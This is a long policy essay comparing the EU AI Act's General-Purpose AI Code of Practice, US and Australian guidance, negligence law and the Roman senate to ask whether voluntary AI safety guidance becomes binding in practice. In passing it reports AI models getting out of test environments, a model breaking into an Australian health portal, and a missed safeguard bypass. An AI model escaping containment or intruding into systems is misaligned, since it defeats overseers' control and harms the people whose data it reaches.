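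A provider can rely on an approved code, but does not have to, to show that it is meeting its duties until there is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to match a law. The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* cites Article 53(4), which requires a provider that uses neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company can therefore decline the code without committing an offence, but it commits one if it cannot show another way of meeting its duties.

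The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the EU AI Act, and the chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. Signatories covered by the safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, documents that no one could force companies to produce under the Seoul pledge.

### What a signature is worth

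| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| Way to show compliance | Follow the code | Other adequate means, which the company must demonstrate |
| Main thing the AI Office monitors | Whether the company follows the code | The measures the company reports |
| Requests for information | Fewer expected | More, and more detailed |
| Effect on a fine | Following the code may reduce it | No such reduction |

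Most of these differences come from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, sets the guidelines out point by point. Like the code, the guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission notes in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Orrick also found that they specify no legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report to the AI Office before it asks. The Commission thus made it more burdensome to decline the code by issuing guidelines that are also non-binding.

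Signatories also get more legal certainty, a lighter administrative burden and a place on a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the office accepts signatories may need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

### Who signed and who refused

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission later listed 21. Some of the small firms in the first group have evidently dropped off, but the large developers remain: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

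Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supports AI safety but considers other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreach. Because it did not sign the other chapters, it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

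Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn in July 2025, writing that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. The first complaint contradicts the Commission's main argument for signing, legal certainty. The second is more serious because, if Kaplan is right, a signatory accepts obligations that legislators never voted for, and a regulator will then check whether it has kept them.

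Meta signed the White House pledge of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the accord of September 2026, but declined the code. Of the four texts, only the code could be used by a regulator when deciding how to treat a company. This suggests that Meta is more willing to make promises when breaking them has no legal consequences. However, the code is also much more detailed than the other three and, unlike them, covers copyright, so Meta may have declined it for those reasons.

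Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence that companies were not literally forced, although the Commission openly made signing more attractive than refusing.

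### What changed on 2 August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. During that time, its staff held technical discussions with the companies about compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers then came into force. Christoph (2026) explains these powers as a sequence in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. Refusing is enough to earn a fine, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.
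2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when the information it has is insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts issues a formal alert about a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply or to reduce a risk. In the extreme, it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

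Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The largest fine for a first violation under the American state laws is $1 million.

If a company under scrutiny offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials have long settled cases in a similar way. The company writes the promise, as Anthropic did to get the American export controls lifted, but in Europe a published statute governs what happens to it.

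Officials intend to talk to companies before considering fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, discussions with companies remain the "first tool of choice", and the AI Office may use the new powers where discussions are not enough. The office is also small for the job; Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

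### Has refusing cost anything?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that those requests were about copyright, while a smaller group of leading developers received questions about safety and security.

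If the guidelines work as written, Meta and the other non-signatories should have received more questions than the signatories. Outsiders cannot check this because the Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv, a news service, asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received the security questions, but none had answered by publication. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Signatories probably had more of that dialogue, so her explanation is consistent with favourable treatment of signatories, but she did not mention signing the code.

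OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies publicly known to have received requests, have both signed the code. Their accidents are enough to explain the requests, but signing did not protect them from questions.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, offers the best evidence that the code influences companies that haven't signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act instead requires non-signatories to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which is slightly different. If officials measure every company against the chapters, the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it. But the chapters cover the same subjects as the articles, so Mätzler's phrase may only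 be shorthand.

Meta has gone sixteen months without any publicly reported penalty for refusing to sign the code. This is weak evidence that refusing has no consequences, because the Commission could not penalise anyone for the first twelve of those months. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Christoph notes that when the Commission enforced an earlier law on online platforms, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

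### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's accidents, in which their models got out of test environments. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Here, officials had a legal power to use when voluntary cooperation did not produce what they wanted.

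Virkkunen has said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Nemko Digital adds that officials asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news service Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices since.

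Officials publicly base these inquiries on the Act. But the questions about outside evaluators are more detailed than the broad duties in Article 55, and the European Commission wrote in July 2026 that the code "further specifies these requirements". The Commission also tells signatories in its guidelines to expect checks on whether they follow the code. The AI Office is therefore likely to compare the companies' answers with the safety chapter, although no public statement links a question to a particular commitment in it.

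The code may be of little use if the Act does not cover the accidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover models still in testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal question in the case. The people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg said the accidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A year before the accidents, Orrick noted that the Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during a model's development, but that the guidelines contained no significant explanation.

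Signing the code probably does not close that gap. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and the code is a way for them to show that they have complied with it. If the Act imposes no duty on companies for models in testing, a signatory that broke a commitment about such a model would most likely face only criticism.

By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

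### Advice that became binding, or a law with an optional route?

The code is better described as an optional way to comply with a binding law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and the Commission published the code a year later, so companies' habit of following the code cannot have produced the legal duties. In Rome, the habit of following the senate's advice came before the legal duty to do so. We can therefore learn little from the European case about whether AI guidance becomes binding through habit.

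A closer Roman parallel is the Porcian law, under which a governor generally needed a senate decree before he led troops out of his province. In that case, an assembly had given the senate's opinion legal consequences. European legislators did something similar for the code, but left companies a much wider exception.

The Commission advises companies, monitors them and enforces the rules itself, whereas the senate needed a willing magistrate or tribune to act on its advice. The Commission's AI Office will still be there when a company releases its next model, unlike the American officials who collected the 2023 pledges. Its lasting relationship with companies resembles the senators' with a consul, except that the companies are not members of the body that advises them.

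Nobody has published a count of promises kept and broken under the code like the one Wang and colleagues made for the White House pledge. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and "are implementing" it. But companies submit their frameworks and model reports to the office confidentially. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, a policy organisation, and other signers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

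The code itself cannot stop a release, but the Commission can force a model off the European market under Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission has not yet used that power, and companies do not need its permission to launch.

Under the Act, the Commission could also formally approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, or a harmonised standard could replace it. A company that followed a suitable standard would be legally presumed to be complying, which is a stronger benefit than the code now gives.

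The part of the code that might still become binding through practice is the detail Kaplan objected to, where the code may go further than the Act. That would depend on how the AI Office treated a developer that met its duties by a method quite different from the code's. If the Office accepted that method, the code would be as optional as the Commission maintains. If it rejected every method that departed from the code, companies would have to follow the code whether or not they had signed it.

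## Official guidance in the United States that hardened, and guidance that did not

Nobody will know for some years whether Europe's AI code has become a duty in practice, so some older guidance from outside AI, whose outcome is known, makes a better test. The Obama administration issued voluntary frameworks on consumer privacy in 2012 and on cybersecurity in 2014. By 2017 every federal agency had to use the cybersecurity framework, although it was still voluntary for private companies. The privacy framework got no further than a draft law that nobody in Congress would sponsor.

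### How a voluntary framework came to bind the government

In 2013, after a series of major data breaches, Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a cybersecurity framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that now houses CAISI. Its framework gave companies a common vocabulary and grouped their cybersecurity work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Congress wrote NIST's role into law in 2014 but kept the framework voluntary.

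In 2016, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the questions in agencies' annual security audits to follow the five functions, according to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. They needed no new law or executive order, and no new posts, since each agency already had a chief information officer in charge of security and an inspector general who audited it. Agencies therefore worked with the framework for about a year before anyone required them to.

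President Trump, a Republican, issued a 2017 executive order requiring agencies to use the framework, which a Democratic president had introduced as advice. The budget office then gave agencies 90 days to report on their cyber risks and on how they were implementing the framework. An agency that did badly risked losing part of its technology budget, and its head was personally responsible.

Liu argues that the framework then spread to private companies through government contracts. The evidence for this step is weaker, because Liu gives no figures on how many companies adopted the framework or on their reasons. The main cybersecurity clause in defence contracts also requires contractors to follow a different, more detailed NIST document, Special Publication 800-171.

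Several states went further and wrote the framework into safe harbours, rules that give legal protection to whoever follows a named standard. Liu lists Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah. In Ohio, a company whose security programme follows the framework has a defence if customers sue it over a data breach. Connecticut's version protects only against punitive damages, the extra sum a court can award to punish a defendant. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law in these states, but after a data breach it lacks a defence that a competitor may have.

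NIST wrote the framework for private infrastructure companies, and it is still voluntary for them. It became mandatory for federal agencies because a presidential order required them to use it.

### The privacy bill that found no sponsor

Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 set out seven rights, including control over what companies collect about a person and a right to see and correct it. Obama promised from the start to "work with Congress to put them into law". Companies were also to turn the rights into voluntary codes of conduct, with help from consumer groups and others.

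In 2015 his administration published a draft act that would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the rights. Companies complained that it would hold back innovation. Consumer advocates thought it was full of loopholes and objected that it would override stronger state laws. With both sides against it, no member of Congress introduced it.

Liu attributes the difference to the powers the government already had. The president could order agencies to use the cybersecurity framework and threaten their budgets, and he could set conditions for contractors. He had no similar power over the companies that collected people's data. The government, Liu writes, "isn't Facebook's customer and doesn't fund Google's IT budget". Only Congress, which was deadlocked, could make the privacy rights binding.

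This explanation fits both cases, but they are also alike in that neither text became a general legal duty for private companies. The cybersecurity framework hardened where the government was regulating itself, and the privacy framework had no equivalent audience. The subjects also differed, since better security protects a company from thieves, whereas limits on collecting data would have reduced the income of companies that sell advertising. Companies might therefore have resisted the privacy rights even if the government had been a large customer.

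Liu wants officials to repeat the cybersecurity sequence with AI. The federal government buys a great deal of AI, and Liu argues that developers value those contracts partly because other customers trust products the government uses. Officials could therefore turn voluntary standards into conditions of federal contracts while Congress debates. Liu regards Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models, as a possible first step towards legislation.

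But a buyer can use this leverage for any purpose. The Pentagon used its position as a customer against Anthropic after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Contracts would make AI safety guidance binding only under an administration that wanted that.

### When companies treat advice as an order

Officials can also influence companies that the government neither owns nor buys from. Federal agencies must consult the public before they issue a regulation, but they can publish guidance quickly and in far greater volume. By law, companies may ignore guidance. Critics have long complained that in practice they can't, and that agencies use guidance to regulate without consulting the public. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, examines whether they are right.

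Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo interviewed 135 people, usually for an hour or more. He began with a few well-connected officials and lawyers, then interviewed others they said knew the subject. About a quarter were career officials, almost half worked in industry, and a fifth came from campaign groups and unions. They covered eight areas of regulation, and nearly half were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

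Parrillo found that the critics were often right about the pressure, but that it usually came from the laws Congress had written rather than from officials trying to coerce anyone. It was strong in some industries and weak in others. The table compares industries where the four sources of pressure he identified are strong with workplace safety, where they are mostly weak or absent outside large firms.

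| Why companies follow guidance | Where the pressure is strong | Workplace safety |
|---|---|---|
| They need the agency's approval | Makers of new drugs, pesticides and car models | No approval needed |
| They deal with the agency constantly | Banks, often examined about once a year | An average employer can expect an inspection about once a century |
| Some employees' job is to keep the agency's trust | Drug and health-care companies | Smaller employers have little safety expertise |
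| Enforcement would be very costly | Hospitals that could lose federal payments | About twelve criminal convictions since 1970 |

Pesticide makers show most clearly how much the need for approval matters. A company must register a new pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and it runs its safety studies as the agency's guidance recommends. Registration is nearly permanent. Afterwards, an EPA official told Parrillo, the same company can answer a request from the agency with "thanks, we're not interested". Because the company and the agency are the same before and after registration, the change in behaviour is good evidence that the approval requirement made the difference.

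An agency's power to delay approval can be enough to make its guidance binding in practice. Carmakers need a certificate for each new model, and a year's wait could let a competitor get ahead, so they do as the EPA asks. A paper mill has to renew its emissions permit every five years, but it can keep operating under the old permit while it waits. A former EPA official said that mills push back harder than carmakers.

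Banks follow guidance partly to keep the goodwill of their examiners. Banking regulations are so complicated that examiners will always find some breach, and a bank wants them to assume it was an honest mistake. A former Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner "this is just guidance". A researcher who had worked in consumer finance thought a bank would give up a business line worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid annoying its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million.

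Some interviewees thought companies worried too much. According to a former official, the FDA staff who approve drugs often don't know that a company is in a dispute with another part of the agency. But companies that believe agencies hold grudges will act on that belief even if it is wrong. Parrillo also cites a statistical study of permits in six states during the 1990s, which found that companies with better environmental records got approvals faster. This could mean that agencies reward cooperation, but well-run companies may also file better applications.

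The people in a company who deal with the agency may care more about good relations with it than the company's lawyers do. In drug companies, these people work in regulatory affairs departments. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said that they regard disagreement with the agency as a failure, and treat its guidance as law even when the company's lawyers tell them it isn't.

Parrillo's interviews suit a subject that people rarely write about, but they record what interviewees believed and remembered, and he did not count how often companies complied. He started with well-connected people in Washington, which may also have led him to large companies with specialist lawyers, the companies most likely to know about guidance and follow it. His account of workplace safety partly corrects for this, because several interviewees described small employers that barely knew the guidance existed.

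The four pressures help explain why the 2012 privacy framework had so little force. Parrillo lists consumer protection by the FTC, the agency that would have enforced the privacy bill, among the areas where these pressures are mostly weak. Companies did not need the FTC's approval to collect data, and most did not deal with it regularly.

The pressures on AI developers vary in strength. The largest developers submit one model after another to the same officials, so they have a relationship to protect. The export controls that officials used in June 2026 also put pressure on developers much as an approval requirement would. Parrillo's findings suggest that developers will follow requests from the White House and the Commerce Department closely, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, even without threats. They also suggest that the same companies will feel much freer to ignore a technical framework that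 no agency enforces.

### The NIST framework for AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and resembles the cybersecurity framework in form, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so it is much broader than the rules for frontier developers.

Colorado gave NIST's framework legal weight in 2024, when it passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Organisations using these systems would have had to take reasonable care, and could have shown this by running a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). This was similar to Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches.

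Colorado's law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis. The governor had set up a working group in October 2025, and legislators adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law focuses on telling consumers when automated tools materially influence decisions about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

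NIST's framework was thus part of a Colorado statute for two years without protecting or binding anyone. Legislators had already replaced that 2024 law when Liu's essay appeared in September 2026. The essay still lists it among the laws filling the gap left by Congress, and describes legislation as difficult to change once established.

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 also rewards use of the framework. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. The law mostly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A developer without such intent is unlikely to break the law, so the protection gives it little reason to adopt the framework.

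The Texas and Colorado laws show that a safe harbour is attractive only if it protects companies from a liability they would otherwise face. Ohio's safe harbour is useful because customers could sue over stolen data without it. Colorado legislators removed the duty of care, and with it most of the reason for companies to want proof that they acted carefully.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted best practice. They therefore have to take a public position on documents like NIST's, but the law offers them no legal protection for following them.

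### Industry practice as evidence of negligence

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight without legislation. Someone suing a company for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. To decide what was reasonable, courts often look at what other companies in the same position do.

Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that this gives voluntary commitments some legal force. When companies regularly take a precaution against a recognised risk, and experts agree that it is sensible, it can become accepted best practice even if some companies don't follow it. Suppose that most frontier developers test new models for help with cyberattacks, but one skips the tests. Criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could present the other developers'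 safety frameworks as evidence that a careful company would have run the tests. They would still have to prove that the tests would have prevented the attack.

Industry practice does not settle the matter, however. In the leading American case, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a storm. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. According to the appeals court, only one company regularly supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owners had done what almost everyone else in the business did.

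The court held the tug owners liable anyway in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap, reliable and could have saved the barges. Courts, rather than the industry, made the final decision on what care required. Medicine is the main exception, since courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other competent doctors do.

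Under the ruling, an AI developer that keeps every promise in its safety framework could still be negligent if every developer's framework omitted a cheap and obvious precaution. A developer that departs from common practice can argue that its own method was just as safe. Keeping the industry's commitments would help a developer in court but not guarantee a win, much as the senate's backing helped Opimius at his trial but could not save Cicero from exile.

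A court would also have few companies from which to infer a common practice. Twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and their thresholds and safeguards differed. A court might find that frontier developers customarily test models for dangerous abilities before release, but it would struggle to find a customary level of danger at which they hold a model back.

Custom can also weaken. Wildeford recalls that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Companies have a reason to promise less if their lawyers expect the promises to be used as evidence, and so do developers that California can fine for breaking their own frameworks.

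Courts have begun to hear negligence claims about AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided what a careful developer would have done. The case supports Wildeford's claim that existing law can reach AI companies, but it does not show how much weight a court would give to voluntary commitments.

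### Australia's dropped guardrails

For a time, Australia looked like a clear case of guidance that failed to harden. In early 2024 the government wrote in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that it would consider mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings. That September it published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" and proposed making a very similar list compulsory. Companies could read the voluntary standard as advance notice of the law.

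Australia did not pass a law making the guardrails mandatory. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails and preferred to rely on existing laws. In October, new guidance with six recommended practices effectively replaced the voluntary standard, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. On 2 December the government released a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and focused on attracting investment in data centres, as Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, described the guardrails as on hold, but Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the governing Labor party had dumped them.

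The government changed course again about seven months later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national AI standards on 15 July 2026. Legislation was expected early in 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls this a reversal of the earlier policy. Much of the announcement dealt with data centres' electricity and water use and with artists' copyright, which had little to do with the old guardrails.

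Rules for frontier developers followed in November, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into an Australian health statistics portal. The breach happened on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, which Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents as a response to the breach.

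The Australian government wants frontier developers to maintain security controls throughout a model's life, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. These duties look more like the Seoul commitments and the American state laws than like Australia's 2024 standard, which was for organisations of every kind.

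Australia is therefore no longer a clear example of guidance that stayed voluntary, but it does not show that habit turns guidance into law. The government abandoned its proposed mandatory guardrails after about fifteen months, and nothing suggests that it returned to regulation because companies had grown used to the voluntary standard. The breach cannot explain the July reversal, since the government did not yet know about it, but the breach does seem to explain why the plans grew to include a safety regulator and compulsory incident reports. Parliament has not yet passed any of these measures.

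## Where the Roman comparison holds and where it fails

In Australia and the United States, habit alone did not turn official guidance into law. The table compares that guidance with the three Roman cases and the four other modern cases on the same five questions.

| Case | Who advises whom | How often followed | Cost of refusal | Can it stop a project? | How it ended, or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
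| Senate advice to magistrates | A lifelong council advises its own members in office | Almost always, on Livy's evidence | Lost commands and troops | It did not stop Popillius, whose captives stayed enslaved until a law passed | Defiance spread after 133 BC |
| Senate opposition to bills | The same council advises proposers | Four of five opposed bills passed; nobody counted the abandoned ones | Feuds, delay, sometimes violence | Mainly through a tribune's veto | Determined proposers got round it |
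| Emergency and imperial decrees | The senate advises consuls, then approves emperors' drafts | Consuls usually acted; generals with armies refused | In the Republic, obeying carried the legal risk | It stopped Gaius Gracchus but not Caesar | Decrees became law under the emperors |
| AI companies' pledges | Governments ask; companies help write the text | Companies could show about half | Criticism | No | New pledges follow old ones |
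| Companies' safety frameworks | Each company advises itself | Until the price looked too high | Criticism; now fines in California | If the company chooses | Three states require frameworks |
| US review of new models | Officials with export powers advise developers | OpenAI accepted the one clear request | Fear of export controls | It delayed GPT-5.6 by thirteen days | The rules are still secret |
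| EU code | The regulator that enforces the AI Act | Most large developers signed; compliance unknown | None known for Meta | The Act can; the code cannot | Still optional |
| Older US and Australian guidance | Agencies advise companies and one another | Closely where companies need approval | Lost budgets, approvals or contracts | Where approval is needed | Some became binding by order; some lapsed |

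Only the first row describes people who kept following advice for generations although no law required them to. Optimists about AI guidance hope the same will happen with it.

### The argument from Rome

The argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion.

1. A consultum was only advice.
2. Magistrates nearly always followed consulta, and bills that the senate opposed usually failed.
3. Certain features of Rome explain this: magistrates belonged to the body that advised them, they went back to it after a year, it controlled money and posts, it had a record of success, they had few alternatives, and centuries of custom supported it.
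4. Voluntary AI guidance shares those features.
5. So voluntary AI guidance will become binding in practice.

In the Republic, a consultum was only advice. Popillius could refuse to follow one, and obeying one did not save Cicero from exile. Modern AI pledges are less purely advisory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that a company that broke the first pledge could face Federal Trade Commission (FTC) action for deceiving consumers.

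The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. According to another legal commentary, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, the FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own principles. A consul made no promise to follow a consultum, so nobody could accuse him of breaking one, and the FTC cannot use this power against a company that has made no promise either.

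Magistrates followed the senate's advice on wars, provinces and money in the early second century BC. But the surviving evidence does not establish that bills usually failed when the senate opposed them, and tribunes, who had a legal veto, did most of the recorded blocking.

The weaker half of the claim matters more for AI safety. Advising a developer how to test a model is like advising a consul how many legions to raise, while advising it not to release the model is like advising Caesar to drop his land bill. Officials have persuaded companies to test, report and delay, but they used a binding order to take two models off the market.

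### Which features mattered in Rome

The best evidence about what made Romans obey the senate comes from the period when that obedience broke down, because some of the six features changed and others did not. In the 50s BC, leading politicians still came from the senate, and its customs were a century older than in Popillius's day, but this was not enough to keep Caesar obedient.

By Caesar's time, trust in the senate's judgement had fallen after its military setbacks, and crowds and armies could give a politician what he had once needed from senators. Caesar had also spent nine years commanding in Gaul, so he had been away from the senate far longer than a consul who served his year and came home. Shared membership and old custom were therefore not enough to keep men obedient. Control over what ambitious men wanted seems to have mattered more, although much else changed in Rome during the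 same century.

### Who plays the senate in AI?

A government is the obvious modern counterpart to the senate, since it gives advice about public dangers to companies that need its goodwill. But the senate could not order anyone to do anything, whereas the Commerce Department can stop exports and the European Commission can fine a company. A company may follow government advice because it fears those powers, as OpenAI probably did in part in June 2026. That fear can make advice binding in practice, but the senate's advice became binding in a different way.

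The closest modern match for *auctoritas* without power may be the British king. In December 2026 developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible AI, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after Charles III invited people to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British and American relations, wrote the text. The king can't punish a company that ignores the principles, so the companies' conduct will be a fairly clean test of whether his standing alone can influence them, but the principles are too new to show a result.

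As a group, the developers come closest to the senate in membership. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers obey that authority because the law requires most of them to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked its peers' verdict could leave the body.

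Outside evaluators, such as METR and the government testing institutes, have technical knowledge but no money or posts to withhold. Companies also have some say over who evaluates them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains its own rules for choosing external reviewers and for when and how much access they get. A presiding consul had a similar advantage in choosing which former consul spoke first. But once the debate began, Devereaux writes, senators could shout for him to consult everyone, split a motion in two or count the quorum.

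One proposal would give evaluators government backing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments define the results they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Gallagher, who favours a similar arrangement, notes that no such institution exists. For now, governments have the legal power, developers share a profession, and evaluators are relatively independent. The senate's influence came from combining shared membership, expertise and control of rewards in one body.

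### The six features in AI

A consul served for one year but spent perhaps three decades in the senate among the colleagues who had advised him. Devereaux estimates that eight quaestors a year, elected at about thirty and living another thirty years, would supply 240 of the senate's 300 members. People do move between AI companies, governments and campaign groups, which gives them some shared outlook. Such ties can also weaken scrutiny, as when a friendly praetor postponed Popillius's trial.

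Roman magistrates held office temporarily and then returned to private life, while the senate that advised them was permanent. In AI, the American officials who ask companies for promises may be gone after the next election, while the companies' chief executives have no fixed term. Repeated dealings between developers and agencies can create some of the same pressure to follow advice, but the agencies' priorities can change faster than the companies' leadership.

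Governments partly share the senate's control of money. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) gives the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. After a presidential order, purchasing rules made it a de facto requirement without a statute. Governments can do the same with AI contracts, but most of a frontier developer's money comes from investors and suppliers of computing power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after Microsoft, the company's main backer, had offered him a job. If anyone in AI controls money as the senate did, it is these funders, who usually gain when a model is released and so have a financial interest in moving quickly.

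Voluntary AI guidance also lacks the senate's record of success. Many senators had commanded armies, and Rome had won its greatest wars under their direction. Nobody has yet guided an industry safely through the dangers that frontier models may pose. Testers who examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch missed a way around its safeguards that other companies soon found. Gallagher reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, still describes the effectiveness of companies' frameworks as uncertain.

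Companies have more alternatives than Roman magistrates had. A general could recruit volunteers or hold his own triumph outside the city, but Rome had only one senate, whereas companies can choose which guidance to sign. Microsoft stayed out of the White House accord in September 2026 and signed the Dumfries House principles in December. Meta signed the accord after refusing the EU's code.

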